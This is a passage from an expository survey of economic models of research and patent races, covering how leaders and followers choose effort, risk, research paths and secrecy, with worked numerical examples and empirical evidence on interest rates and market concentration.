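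Linear costs with the Tullock rule are a special case of the model in Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*. Applying their equations to the same contest, with a prize of 100, a required lead of two and no discounting, separates the two changes:

| Rule and cost of effort | Value of the tie to each side | Leader's spending, one ahead | Follower's spending, one behind | Leader's chance of winning the prize |
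|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction, linear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Tullock, linear | 18.6 | 12.3 | 2.8 | 91% |
| Tullock, squared | 28.8 | 8.5 | 3.4 | 81% |

Luck is enough to keep the follower in the contest, but squared costs make the contest more even. One reason is that extra spending improves a side's odds by less. A side that outspends its rival four to one has an 80 per cent chance of winning a battle if costs are linear. If costs are squared, four times the money buys only twice the effort, and the chance falls to 67 per cent. The other reason is that a closer contest makes the tie more valuable, so the follower has more to gain from reaching it.

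The gap between the two cases widens quickly as the lead grows:

| Leader's lead | Effort ratio, squared costs | Leader's chance in the next battle | Effort ratio, linear costs | Leader's chance in the next battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 61% | 4.37 | 81% |
| 2 | 2.49 | 71% | 44.5 | 98% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 80% | about 4,000 | over 99.9% |

With linear costs, a follower that is three victories behind has almost given up, even though luck still decides each battle. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (Hammond, 2022) studies an extreme case in which two players pay to move a counter along an endless line, again with the Tullock rule and linear costs. In each equilibrium, both spend heavily only when the counter is near one point, which Hammond calls the battlefield. Once the counter moves away, the losing player cuts spending to almost nothing, while the other cuts back much more slowly.

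The battlefield can be at any point on the line, depending on what the players expect of each other, so the same position can be winning in one equilibrium and losing in another. These equilibria exist only if the two players' prizes are within about 0.01 per cent of each other. On a long line with two ends, changing their relative prizes by roughly that much is enough to shift dominance from one player to the other. A long contest can magnify a tiny difference in incentives, much as patience does in Konrad and Kovenock's tug-of-war.

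### A payment for every battle

A follower may also keep trying because each battle brings its own reward. In a research race, this could be knowledge that lowers the firm's costs in other products. *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) adds such rewards to a multi-stage race in which every battle is an all-pay auction. Without these rewards, two equal sides fight only when they are level, and the loser gives up after the first defeat.

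Suppose that the final prize is 100 and that the winner of each battle also receives 10. The sides then fight every battle, but not equally hard:

| Position | Leader's average spending | Follower's average spending | Follower's chance in the next battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 55 (each side) | 55 (each side) | 50% |
| Follower one victory behind | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5% |
| Follower two or more behind | 5 | 5 | 50% |

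A follower two victories behind is more likely to win the next battle than a follower one behind, because the leader doesn't mind if its lead shrinks from two to one. With a lead of one, it can still defend its position strongly enough to expect a profit equal to the whole final prize. At a lead of two, both sides therefore fight only for the payment of 10, and each has an even chance of winning. At a lead of one, the leader would return to a tie and lose that expected profit if it were defeated, so it has 110 at stake while the follower still has only 10.

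Konrad and Kovenock conclude that a follower far behind can catch up with considerable probability. But small payments for each battle, while they keep the follower active, do little for its chance of winning the final prize. Suppose that the first side to win three battles takes the prize and the leader has already won two. The follower must win the next battle, then win again when it is one behind, and then win the last battle from a tie. Its chance of doing so is 0.5 × 0.045 × 0.5, or about 1 per cent. With a payment of 100 for each battle, as much as the final prize, its chance would rise to about 6 per cent. If a coin toss decided every battle, its chance would be 12.5 per cent.

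A penalty for final defeat can also keep a follower trying, even when the higher effort always wins. Karagözoğlu and colleagues describe a tug-of-war model by Agastya and McAfee in which the loser incurs a loss rather than getting nothing. In one kind of equilibrium, effort tends to rise as either side gets close to victory. In another, both sides stop making an effort partway through, and the contest never ends.

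### When early victories stop counting

Deng and colleagues call a contest exchangeable if the order of past victories does not affect what follows. Tugs-of-war and multi-stage races are both exchangeable. An early victory in such a contest always counts as much as a later one, so a lucky start can discourage the rival permanently. In a long tug-of-war, the leader's chance of final victory approaches certainty as its lead grows, even if the finish is still far away.

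The order does matter if a side must win several battles in a row. Suppose that two victories in a row win a prize of 100, under the Tullock rule with linear costs. After the first battle, the leader needs one more victory, as it would in a tug-of-war with a required lead of two. But if the follower wins the next battle, it takes the lead itself instead of just drawing level. This makes a victory more valuable to the follower:

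| Contest | Follower's spending after one defeat | Leader's spending | Leader's chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of two | 2.8 | 12.3 | 91% |
| Two in a row | 10.5 | 21.1 | 75% |

The leader still spends twice as much as the follower, so this is increasing dominance by the investment test. But Deng and colleagues proved that a side with any given number of consecutive victories has close to an even chance of winning the prize if the contest requires a long enough run. The two sides together then spend almost as much as the prize is worth. In an exchangeable contest, their total spending stays clearly below the value of the prize, however long the contest is.

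Random events can have the same effect. In another version, a reset may return both sides of a tug-of-war to the start after each battle. If winning requires a large enough lead, resets are likely to erase many leads before anyone wins, and total spending again approaches the value of the prize.

Deng and colleagues also describe an industry with one incumbent, where occasional changes in technology or taste reopen the competition. The incumbent has a large advantage in each contest, but the prize goes to whichever firm is the incumbent after the last one. If the incumbent wins each contest 95 per cent of the time, its chance of winning 50 in a row is only about 8 per cent. Leadership can therefore change hands even though the incumbent is the favourite in every contest.

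They cite Nokia, which lost its dominance when smartphones arrived, and Kodak, which lost its dominance when photography became digital, as examples, but they did not test the model on either industry. The result also depends on the changes being large enough to reopen the whole contest. A change that left the incumbent's earlier victories intact would not give the challenger the same hope.

### When the leader's work helps or hinders the follower

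The Tullock rule also works against a follower, because the more effort the leader makes, the less the follower gains from extra effort of its own. Suppose the leader makes 20 units of effort and the follower makes 10. One more unit would raise the follower's chance of winning by 2.2 percentage points. If the leader made 30 units instead, that unit would add only 1.8 points.

In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, Sorokin and Matros (2026) use "suppression" to mean that extra effort by the firm investing more makes the other firm's extra effort less effective. The Tullock rule always has this property, and the all-pay auction is the extreme case. In the opposite case, empowerment, the first firm's extra effort makes the other firm's more effective. Sorokin and Matros suggest that strong patents lead to suppression in research. Where knowledge spreads easily through imitation or departing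 staff, a leader's discoveries may instead make the follower's research more productive.

Their model allows for both cases. If two firms make efforts *x* and *y*, the first firm's chance of winning is

1/2 + (x − y)(c − b(x + y) + axy),

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. The constants *b* and *c* are positive and determine how effective a firm's own effort is. The sign of *a* determines how the firms' efforts interact, with suppression if it is positive and empowerment if it is negative.

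This example uses *b* = 1.0625, *c* = 1, a prize of 1 and a cost of 0.5 per unit of effort. If *a* is −2, two equal firms each choose an effort of 0.20. If one then raised its effort to 0.40, the other's best reply would be to raise its own to 0.22. If *a* is 1, both firms start at 0.27, and if one raised its effort to 0.50, the other's best reply would be to cut its own to 0.22.

Empowerment thus makes a firm respond more strongly to a rival that outspends it, but does not necessarily increase research. In this example, the two equal firms work harder under moderate suppression because pulling ahead brings a greater advantage. Their effort is highest when *a* is about 2.3 and falls under stronger suppression.

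The model has only one battle, and being behind in it means only that a firm is investing less than its rival at that moment. The firms are equal and neither has won anything earlier, so the results do not show that spillovers would keep a follower trying after a series of defeats. In a longer contest, the follower might benefit from the leader's discoveries without doing more research, as an entrant does when it waits for an incumbent to share its data.

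## Whether the race has a finishing line

Most of the contests described so far end when one side wins a prize. But in many industries, each improvement leaves room for another, and firms earn profits throughout the race that depend on the gap between them. Budd and colleagues model this kind of race.

Without a final prize, a lead is worth the extra profit it brings for as long as it lasts. Suppose that a lead adds 0.5 a year to a firm's profit and that the interest rate is 5 per cent. If the follower catches up at a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, the lead lasts five years on average and is worth 0.5 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 2. If the hazard rate is only 0.02, the lead is worth 7.1. A leader may therefore invest just to make its lead safer, then invest less once the lead is safe enough. The follower has a reason to keep investing as long as it has some chance of regaining the lead.

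### Step-by-step innovation

The best-known model of this kind is in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000), which appeared in a journal the following year. Two firms share each industry, and every innovation cuts a firm's production cost by the same proportion. Their profits depend on how many innovations separate them. A follower must draw level with the leader before it can overtake, but a single success is enough to draw level, however far behind it is.

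In the simplest version, a lead can never exceed one step. Suppose customers spend 1 a year on the industry's products. A leader earns almost all of this, a follower earns nothing, and two level firms earn a third each. Research costs a firm five times the square of its hazard rate each year, and the interest rate is 3 per cent. Level firms then choose a hazard rate of 0.336 steps a year, and a follower chooses 0.194.

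Level firms do more research than a follower because pulling ahead would raise a firm's yearly profit by two-thirds, while drawing level would raise it by only one-third. Aghion and colleagues call this the motive to escape competition. The difference between the two gains comes from the joint-profit effect. The follower also outspends the leader, which does no research in this version. The model excludes longer leads, but with innovations this large the leader would have little reason to seek one, because it already earns almost all the revenue.

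When longer leads are possible, the result depends on how similar the products are. Aghion and colleagues worked out the case of very small innovations. If customers see the products as different, a leader does about as much research as a firm level with its rival. A follower *n* steps behind does about *n* times as much, because one success would erase all *n* steps, so there is action-reaction for any lead longer than one step. If the products are identical, the leader invests more and followers do almost no research, because level firms compete away their profits and catching up brings no immediate profit.

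Followers may also catch up by imitation. If imitation closes the gap at a rate of 0.1 a year in the example above, level firms cut their effort to 0.258 and followers cut theirs to 0.145. But the firms are level 32 per cent of the time, up from 22 per cent, and while they are level both try to advance the best technology. So the best technology improves 0.166 times a year on average, compared with 0.151 without imitation. If imitation is ten times as fast, a lead disappears so quickly that few firms try to gain one, and the best technology improves only 0.112 times a year.

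A follower that can erase a ten-step gap with one success has an unusually strong reason to try. Aghion and colleagues also computed a version in which catching up is harder the further behind a firm is. Followers did less research, while leaders and firms that were level did more, because each step ahead now made the leader safer.

### When a narrow lead is not worth extending

Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, found that competition is not generally fiercest when the firms are closest. In this model, a firm invests either when it is behind, to regain the lead, or when it is far enough ahead, to put its rival out of reach.

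A firm with a narrow lead may have neither motive. Suppose again that a lead adds 0.5 a year to profit and the interest rate is 5 per cent, and that the follower's hazard rate for drawing level is 0.2 when it is one step behind, 0.15 when two behind and 0.02 when three behind. Leaving aside research costs, a one-step lead is worth 2, a two-step lead 2.5 and a three-step lead 7.1. The second step adds only 0.5 and the third adds 4.6, so a leader has much more reason to invest once it is two steps ahead. The same industry could show action-reaction at small gaps and increasing dominance at larger ones.

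### Why low interest rates favour the leader

A lower interest rate makes future profits more valuable to both firms, and it raises the value of a lead more the longer the lead is expected to last. If the rate falls from 5 to 1 per cent, the value of the lead that lasts five years on average rises from 2 to 2.4. The value of the lead with a hazard rate of 0.02, which lasts 50 years on average, rises from 7.1 to 16.7.

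In *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth*, Liu, Mian and Sufi (2022) built a theory of market concentration on this difference. In their introductory example, two firms can be level, one step apart or two steps apart. Level firms each earn 0.5 a year. A leader earns 1 and a follower nothing, whether the gap is one step or two. The second step therefore doesn't raise the leader's yearly profit, but it makes the lead permanent.

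If research costs 50 times the square of the hazard rate each year, their equations give these efforts:

| Interest rate | Level, each firm | Leader, one ahead | Follower, one behind | Leader's chance of completing the next step first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.037 | 28% |
| 5% | 0.074 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 49% |
| 2% | 0.187 | 0.180 | 0.106 | 63% |
| 1% | 0.379 | 0.375 | 0.196 | 66% |

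The follower works harder at high interest rates and the leader works harder at low ones. The fall from 5 to 2 per cent shows why:

1. A permanent lead brings in 1 a year forever, so its value rises from 20 to 50.
2. Level firms fight harder for this larger prize. Each now spends 1.74 a year on research, up from 0.28, while earning only 0.5.
3. This expensive fight awaits a follower that catches up. The follower's gain from drawing level rises only from 5.6 to 10.6.
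4. The leader can avoid the fight by taking one more step. Its gain from doing so rises from 5.4 to 18.0.

Liu and colleagues proved that the leader's effort always rises by more than the follower's when the interest rate falls. The interest rate at which the leader's effort overtakes the follower's is just under 5 per cent in the table. It would be just under 50 per cent if research cost a hundredth as much, because each step would take less time and less interest would build up.

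In the full model of Liu and colleagues, leads have no upper limit and none is assumed to be permanent. The follower gradually catches up through diffusion. For the main proof, the cost of research rises in proportion to effort, so a firm generally works either at full speed or not at all. Both firms invest when the gap is small. Beyond a certain gap, the follower stops investing, while the leader continues in order to build a buffer against falling back. At a still larger gap, the leader stops too, which Liu and colleagues call the "lazy monopolist" effect.

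A lower interest rate makes both firms willing to invest at wider gaps, but it can slow overall progress. Suppose full effort completes 0.2 steps a year and diffusion gives the follower another 0.1. At the initial interest rate, followers invest when they are at most two steps behind, and leaders when they are at most three ahead. The industry then spends 62 per cent of its time at gaps where the follower doesn't invest. If a lower rate raises these limits to four and eight steps, that share rises to 85 per cent, and average progress falls from 0.14 to 0.12 steps a year. Liu and colleagues proved that as the interest rate approaches zero, followers stop investing almost everywhere and progress falls to the pace set by diffusion.

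This result requires followers to catch up step by step. If they could always jump past the leader, lower interest rates would speed up innovation. *The Dynamics of Bertrand Price Competition with Cost-Reducing Investments* (Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning, 2015) analysed a market where a firm can invest to leapfrog its rival's costs, and found that leapfrogging is the typical outcome. Liu and colleagues showed that their introductory result still holds if followers can sometimes leapfrog, but they only conjectured that the full result does.

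### What the evidence on interest rates shows

Liu and colleagues fitted the model to United States data for 1984–2000 and 2001–2016. Between these periods, the real interest rate they used fell from 4.69 to 1.09 per cent, yearly productivity growth fell from 1.10 to 0.76 per cent, and profits rose from 14 to 17 per cent of revenue. The model reproduces the growth and profit figures almost exactly, but this is weak evidence for the model because Liu and colleagues chose four parameters to match those four figures.

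The timing has since turned out to be a more serious problem. In the original calculation, a fall in the interest rate from 4 to 2 per cent raised productivity growth for only about two months before growth dropped below its old level. Chikis, Goldberg and López-Salido (2023) found an error in the time scale and missing terms in the growth calculation, which they reported in *A Comment on “Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth”*. After they corrected both, the boom lasted about 20 years and the gap between leaders and followers widened much more slowly. The long-run theory still stands, but a 20-year boom is longer than the period of slow growth that the model was meant to explain.

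Kroen, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide a more direct test in *Falling Rates and Rising Superstars*. They measured unexpected interest rate movements in the half-hour around announcements by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, from 1994 to 2019. They compared the top 5 per cent of listed firms in each industry, ranked by market value, with the rest.

When the central bank's rate was near zero, an unexpected fall of 0.1 percentage points cut the leaders' borrowing costs by 0.28 points more than the followers' after two years. The leaders' property, plant and equipment grew 7 per cent more. These advantages shrank when rates were higher, and Kroen and colleagues estimated that they would disappear at a rate of about 5 per cent. Estimates from individual outcomes, such as debt or acquisitions, ranged from 3.9 to 8.7 per cent.

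The half-hour windows make it unlikely that some other event caused the immediate changes in share prices. The evidence applies less directly to research races, because the leaders are the most valuable firms, which need not have the best technology, and the investment is in buildings, machines and acquisitions. Leaders may also have invested more simply because their credit became cheaper, an explanation that Kroen and colleagues offer alongside the strategic one. They do not claim to have shown that decades of falling rates caused the rise in concentration.

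Garg and Weber (2025) found nearly the opposite in a preliminary draft, *Monetary Policy, Industry Leaders and Growth*. In 86 American industries from 1991 to 2023, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates was followed ten quarters later by an increase of about 5 per cent in a standard index of concentration. Falling rates had no significant effect. Garg and Weber argue that leaders' profits vary less over the business cycle, so investors demand a smaller increase in returns from them when monetary policy tightens. But their industry figures are weaker evidence of causation than the announcement data, because they use ordinary rate changes, which often respond to booms.

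### Racing to release a new version

In these models, a firm's progress reaches customers as soon as it happens, but a software company can improve its product for months before releasing a new version. *The timing of version releases* (Borkovsky, 2017) presents a computer model of two firms that decide how much to spend on research and when to pay the cost of releasing the results.

Whether the firms race to preempt each other or accommodate each other depends mainly on how much their products differ in matters of taste, such as layout or style. The profits in the model by Aghion and colleagues suggest why this matters. When innovations are very large, pulling ahead from a tie raises a firm's profit by two-thirds of the industry's revenue if the products are moderately good substitutes, and by about nine-tenths if they are very close substitutes.

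Release costs also mean that a firm can lead in the laboratory without leading in the market. It may have the better technology but keep selling the older product until the improvement justifies a new version. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, firms could also withhold an innovation to prevent rivals from copying it from the finished product. Leaders sometimes did so, but never when the latest innovation was only one step ahead of the follower.

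### How to tell which kind of race it is

A real industry may have both a final prize and profits along the way, and their relative weight depends on the firms' patience. Suppose that a prize of 100 is thirty years away and that the leader earns 1 a year until then. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the prize is worth 5.7 today and the yearly profits are worth 9.4, so the race is closer to an endless one. At 3 per cent, the prize is worth 41 and the profits 20, so the finish matters more.

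One way to test whether a race has a finishing line is to compare how much rivals spend each time they are level. In Vickers's three-step race, level firms work more than twice as hard when both have one step left as they do at the start. In an endless race, they work equally hard each time they draw level, if costs and demand have not changed. Rising spending by level rivals may therefore mean that a finish is near, but a growing market or cheaper research could also cause it.

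An observer can also look at what happens after a large success. The success was probably the finish if both the winner and the loser stop their research, but not if both start work on the next improvement. A race with no official end can still acquire a finish if some lead becomes impossible to reverse, as the two-step lead does in the example by Liu and colleagues. A history of followers recovering from similar gaps would be evidence that the lead can be reversed.

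Interest rates could help distinguish the two kinds of race, because they can affect the leader's effort in opposite ways. In the two-stage race for a fixed prize, a higher discount rate makes the leader work harder and hardly changes the follower's effort. In the example by Liu and colleagues, a higher rate cuts the leader's effort by more than the follower's. To use this test on real firms, an observer would have to separate the effect of impatience from changes in the cost of borrowing, which may differ between leaders and followers.

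## Whether the follower can take a riskier or different path

In most of the models so far, a firm decides only how much to spend on research. Real laboratories also choose between safe and risky projects, and between a rival's approach and a different one. A riskier project or a different approach can give a follower a better chance of taking the lead, even while slowing its average progress.

### A gamble that is worse on average

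Suppose a follower is two steps behind with one period left, and the leader has stopped advancing. Whichever firm is ahead at the end takes the prize. The follower can take one step for certain, or try a project with a 20 per cent chance of three steps and an 80 per cent chance of none. The gamble brings only 0.6 steps on average, but it wins the prize one time in five, while the certain step would still leave the follower one step behind. The gamble also raises the leader's expected final lead from 1 step to 1.4.

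With two periods left, the follower should play safe. Two certain steps would bring it level with the leader, giving it a 50 per cent chance of winning if a coin toss settles ties, whereas it would win only 36 per cent of the time by gambling twice. The bad gamble is worth taking only when there is too little time to catch up safely.

Followers may also prefer risk in a race with no deadline. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral 2003) gives conditions under which the leader in an endless race chooses a safe technology and the follower a risky one, in line with the sporting idea that the side behind has nothing to lose. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Anderson and Cabral 2004), firms choose how much the gap between them varies but not its average movement. Profits have an upper and a lower limit, so a firm far ahead has little left to gain and a firm far behind has little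 left to lose. Patient firms play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

Anderson and Cabral also found a condition under which both firms take risks while they are close together, so that a dominant firm emerges quickly without either having to outspend the other. If the gap between them moves one step up or down at random each period, one firm needs 100 periods on average to build a ten-step lead, but only 25 if the gap moves two steps at a time.

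*Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (Park, 1987) models a two-stage race between firms with different abilities to innovate. The leader invests more than the follower, but the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that require the same effort on average. Suppose one path takes ten months for certain, and the other takes either two or eighteen months with equal probability. If the leader will finish in six months, the follower is certain to lose on the first path but has an even chance of winning on the second.

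These gambles can be wasteful for society. Judd (2003), in *Closed-loop equilibrium in a multi-stage innovation race*, found that competing firms put relatively too much money into risky projects, although the calculations cover only races for small prizes.

### How far behind a follower will keep gambling

A follower that can gamble may stay in a race that it would otherwise leave at once. In the model by Chang Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, each active firm pays the same yearly cost, and only the firm currently ahead can make the discovery. Safe work moves both firms forward at the same steady speed, so a follower that worked safely would never catch up. A risky project makes progress uncertain. (The title refers to a desperate long throw in American football.)

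Take the patent from the race with a month's head start, worth 10 million, with a research cost of 1 million a year, a hazard rate of 0.5 and no discounting. Measure progress in years of safe work, and suppose that the result of a year's risky work has a standard deviation of one such year. Chang Liu's equations then give the lead at which the follower quits:

| Average progress from a year of risky work | Lead at which the follower quits |
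|---|---|
| 1 year (the same as safe work) | 1.64 years |
| 0.5 years | 1.36 years |
| None | 1.15 years |

The follower gambles whenever the lead is too small to make it quit, even when the gamble brings no progress on average. In the middle row, a follower that starts half a year behind loses another half-year's progress on the leader each year on average, but it has about a 40 per cent chance of drawing level before the leader makes the discovery or the gap grows wide enough to make it quit. As the uncertainty in the risky project approaches zero, the lead needed to make the follower quit does too, and the result is ε-preemption.

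The leader chooses safe work if the gamble is no better on average. If the gamble is better by up to about a third in this example, the leader still chooses safe work when its lead is narrow, but gambles when the follower is close to quitting. At that point, a little more progress would leave the leader alone in the race, and the follower is unlikely to catch up even if the gamble goes badly. If the gamble is better than that, both firms always take it.

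In the basic model, the follower cannot win from behind, so it has no reason to stay in the race unless it can take a gamble. Chang Liu relaxed this assumption in an extension that also allows a prize for the loser.

### Choosing a different path from the leader

Even without a riskier project to choose, a follower can take a different research path from the leader's, so that the two firms don't necessarily succeed or fail together. Cabral analysed this choice in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*. In his model, the firms have equal, fixed research budgets, and their joint profits are the same whatever the gap between them, so neither a difference in effort nor the efficiency effect can explain a growing lead.

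Cabral gives the example of two laboratories that each choose a ceramic to test as a superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance. If both test the same ceramic, it works for both or for neither, so the gap between them stays the same. If they test different ones, their results are independent and the gap can change.

The leader prefers to copy and the follower prefers to differ. A leader that is far enough ahead already earns the highest possible profit, so it has less to gain from a longer lead than it has to lose from a shorter one. For the follower, the opposite is true. Say that the leader's position is worth 0.80 now, 0.85 if it gains a step and 0.70 if it loses one, and that the follower's position is always worth 1 minus the leader's. The better path succeeds half the time and the worse one 40 per cent of the time:

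| Choice of paths | Chance that the gap widens | Chance that it narrows | Average change in the leader's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leader better, follower worse | 30% | 20% | −0.005 |
| Leader worse, follower better | 20% | 30% | −0.020 |

If the leader always took the better path, the follower would always take the worse one. The leader would then switch to the worse path too, and the follower would switch to the better one. Each firm therefore has to be unpredictable, as in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. With these values, the leader takes the better path 80 per cent of the time and the follower takes it 20 per cent of the time.

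The leader therefore completes 0.48 steps per period on average and the follower 0.42, so the expected gap grows by 0.06 each period. If both always took the better path, the gap would never change. By differing, the follower has a 14 per cent chance of gaining a step on the leader each period and a 20 per cent chance of losing one. It accepts these odds because gaining a step raises its payoff by 0.10, while losing one lowers its payoff by only 0.05.

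### When Cabral's result fails

The firms take different paths only if the two paths are almost equally promising. If one is much better, both firms take it. In the example, with the values of the positions held fixed, this happens once the worse path's chance of success falls below one-third.

The lead must also be long enough that the leader has more to lose than to gain. With a short lead, the leader's next step may greatly increase its profit. The leader then has a reason to differ and the follower to copy, so the leader, rather than the follower, may take the worse path. Cabral found such cases, with impatient firms, in which the expected gap shrinks. Under further conditions on profits and patience, however, the result holds for leads of any length.

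When two firms take the same path, their luck can be imperfectly correlated, but the correlation must be the same whichever path they share. If it were higher on the worse path, the leader would have a reason to choose that path, and the gap might shrink.

Cabral's firms also choose at the same time, and it is not clear that the result holds if one firm can see the other's choice before making its own. With the values in the example, a leader that could see the follower's choice would always copy it, and the gap would never change. If the follower could see the leader's choice instead, it would always take the other path. The leader would then choose the better path every time, and the gap would widen by an average of 0.10 steps per period.

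The result is also unlikely to extend simply to three or more firms. Cabral compares the model to sailing. In a race between two boats, the leader can protect its position by matching the other boat's course, so that both meet the same wind. A leader with several boats behind it cannot copy them all if they go in different directions.

### When the leader copies the follower

Dana (2005), in *Strategic Differentiation and Strategic Emulation in Games with Uncertainty*, gives a more general condition. Firms choose different paths if one firm's success makes the other's less valuable, and the same path if it makes the other's more valuable. Suppose a success is worth 10 to a firm whose rival fails but only 4 if both succeed, and each path works half the time, independently of the other. Each firm then expects to earn 2 if they take the same path and 3.5 if they take different ones. In Cabral's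 race, a step forward is worth more to the leader when the follower also advances, but less to the follower when the leader does, so the leader prefers the same path and the follower prefers a different one.

An incumbent may copy a newcomer's technology even if it expects the technology to be worse. *Strategic experimentation and disruptive technological change* (Schivardi and Schneider, 2008) models a startup that uses a new design of unknown quality and an incumbent that can keep its old design or switch for good. Suppose the old design succeeds 55 per cent of the time and the new one either 20 or 80 per cent, with equal probability. The old design is slightly better on average. But if the incumbent keeps it and the new design turns out well, the startup will gain on the incumbent by an average of a quarter of a step per period. If both use the new design, neither has an advantage, however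 good the design is. An incumbent with a large market share may therefore give up the better average to remove the risk of losing ground.

As the incumbent loses market share, it becomes less willing to switch to the startup's design, because using a different one gives it a chance to recover. In Schivardi and Schneider's simulations, a startup with a superior design was more likely to take over if the design performed poorly at first. The incumbent then delayed copying it, and by the time the startup caught up, the incumbent was more inclined to gamble on its old design.

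A leader can also cancel out a follower's gamble by copying it. If the leader in the two-step example could take the same 20 per cent chance, and both projects succeeded or failed together, the leader would be certain to keep its lead. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) predicted that risk-taking in a two-person contest depends heavily on how closely the risky outcomes are linked, as well as on the size of the lead, and their laboratory subjects mostly chose as predicted. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those ahead.

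### An unconventional technology as a way back

A follower may also take a different path because the usual one has become too expensive. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Andrews (2016) modelled two firms on a quality ladder, where each innovation produces a better version of the same product. Each firm chooses its effort and either a "standard" or a "crazy" technology. The crazy technology is less likely to succeed for a given effort, but one success with either technology puts the follower a step ahead of the leader.

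The standard technology costs the follower more as the gap grows, because the follower has more of the leader's knowledge and skills to acquire. The crazy technology doesn't use that knowledge, so its cost stays the same. Suppose a 10 per cent yearly chance of success with the standard technology costs the follower 2 million when it is one step behind, 3 million at two steps and 5 million at three. If the same chance with the crazy technology always costs 4 million, the follower switches to it at a gap of three steps and doesn't switch back until it has taken the lead.

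Andrews illustrates the choice with the search for better superconductors in the 1980s. Most researchers expected progress from organic compounds, but Bednorz and Müller, at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, were not experts in those. They tried perovskites, a family of metal oxides, and found one that superconducted at 30 kelvin, far above the previous record. Andrews says their choice made sense because learning a separate and increasingly crowded field would have taken them so much effort.

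The crazy technology limits the discouragement effect. With only the standard technology, the follower works less as the gap grows and eventually stops, which can make the lead permanent. Once the follower has switched to the crazy technology, its effort no longer depends on the gap. The leader then can't discourage it by moving further ahead, and continues to innovate only for the higher profits.

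The follower may still make slower progress just after switching. In one of Andrews's simulations, it switched to the crazy technology at a gap of two steps and worked harder than it would have with only the standard technology, but succeeded less often. It switched because the saving in cost outweighed the lower chance of success. At gaps of three steps or more, it succeeded more often than it would have without the crazy technology.

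The crazy technology also affects firms that are not using it. If it becomes slightly cheaper, falling far behind does less harm and a long lead is worth less, so both firms work less hard while they are close together. They then take longer to move apart, and a follower that does fall far behind works harder and returns to the lead sooner. The firms therefore spend less time at the gaps where the follower uses the crazy technology.

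## Whether rivals can see each other's progress

A leader can copy a follower's research path only if it can see that path, and can respond to a burst of effort from the follower only if it notices in time. In most of the models so far, each firm can see how far its rival has got, but real laboratories often work in secret and choose which results to announce.

### Catching up before the leader notices

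In the last of the three models in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, each firm knows what its rival did in earlier periods but not what its rival is doing in the current one. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. Its progress does not depend on luck. The first firm to complete a fixed number of steps wins. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and if they are tied, each has an even chance of winning.

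A follower two or more steps behind quits, because even its fastest move would leave it behind a leader that keeps going. A follower one step behind can catch up by taking two steps while the leader takes one, and the leader finds out too late to prevent it.

Suppose that the prize is 20, a slow move costs 1 and a fast move costs 3. The leader is two steps from the end and the follower three. If the leader goes fast, it wins at once and earns 17. If it goes slowly, its profit depends on the follower:

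- If the follower quits, the leader takes another slow step and earns 20 − 2 = 18.
- If the follower goes fast, each firm has one step left. Both then go fast, to avoid losing to a rival that goes further, and each expects to earn 10 − 3 = 7. The leader has already paid 1 for its slow move, so it earns 6.

If the follower were certain to quit, the leader would save money by going slowly, and the follower would then want to catch up. If the follower were certain to go fast, the leader would go fast too, and the follower's money would be wasted. Each firm therefore chooses at random. The leader goes fast with probability 4/7, so the follower has a 3/7 chance of reaching a position worth 7, which just covers the cost of 3. The follower quits with probability 11/12, so the leader expects 17 at either speed.

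The follower draws level only if it goes fast while the leader goes slowly, which happens one time in 28. It wins half of those races, or less than 2 per cent of all races. Secrecy stops the follower from always giving up, but the race still shows increasing dominance on the investment test, because the leader spends 2.1 on average in this period and the follower 0.25.

Fudenberg and colleagues remark that a larger prize raises the follower's expected effort and makes leapfrogging more likely, but their equations give the opposite result at this position. With a prize of 40, the leader goes fast with probability 14/17 and the follower quits with probability 21/22, so the follower's chance of drawing level falls from 3.6 to 0.8 per cent. The leader now has more to lose by being caught, so a smaller chance that the follower stays in the race is enough to make the leader consider the expensive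 fast move.

A larger prize lets the follower compete from more positions. With a prize of 20, a follower one step behind may try to catch up only if the leader is at most five steps from the end. With a prize of 40, the limit is eleven steps. If the leader is further from the end than that, catching up would lead to a race too long and costly to be worth joining.

The result also depends on how long a move stays hidden. Suppose that firms see each other's moves twice as often, and that each move covers half the distance at half the cost. A follower can now gain only half a step before the leader responds, so a follower that is a whole step behind quits. As the lag shrinks towards zero, so does the lead that makes the follower quit, and ε-preemption returns. (A lag also makes it harder for rivals to hold back together: in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), mutual restraint becomes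 more difficult to sustain the longer a firm can speed up undetected.)

The follower's expected profit is zero in this game no matter how long the lag is. Fudenberg and colleagues doubted that this would hold if discovery were uncertain enough and the lag long enough. In Lee and Wilde's race, where firms never react to each other, more than one firm can make a profit.

### When a success stays secret

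Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, also hides completed stages. Firms choose their effort freely in Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race, but each sees only its own progress until one of them wins the patent.

Each firm therefore has to guess which stage its rival has reached. Suppose that the rival completes the first stage at a hazard rate of 0.3 a year and the second at 0.6. If it has not won after one year, there is a 21 per cent chance that it has reached the second stage. The chance rises to 44 per cent after five years without a win but never passes 50 per cent, because a rival that reached the second stage long ago would probably have won by now.

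As each firm increasingly suspects that its rival has reached the second stage, a firm still in the first stage becomes discouraged and gradually slows down. A firm already in the second stage gradually speeds up, because it thinks the race is probably closer than before.

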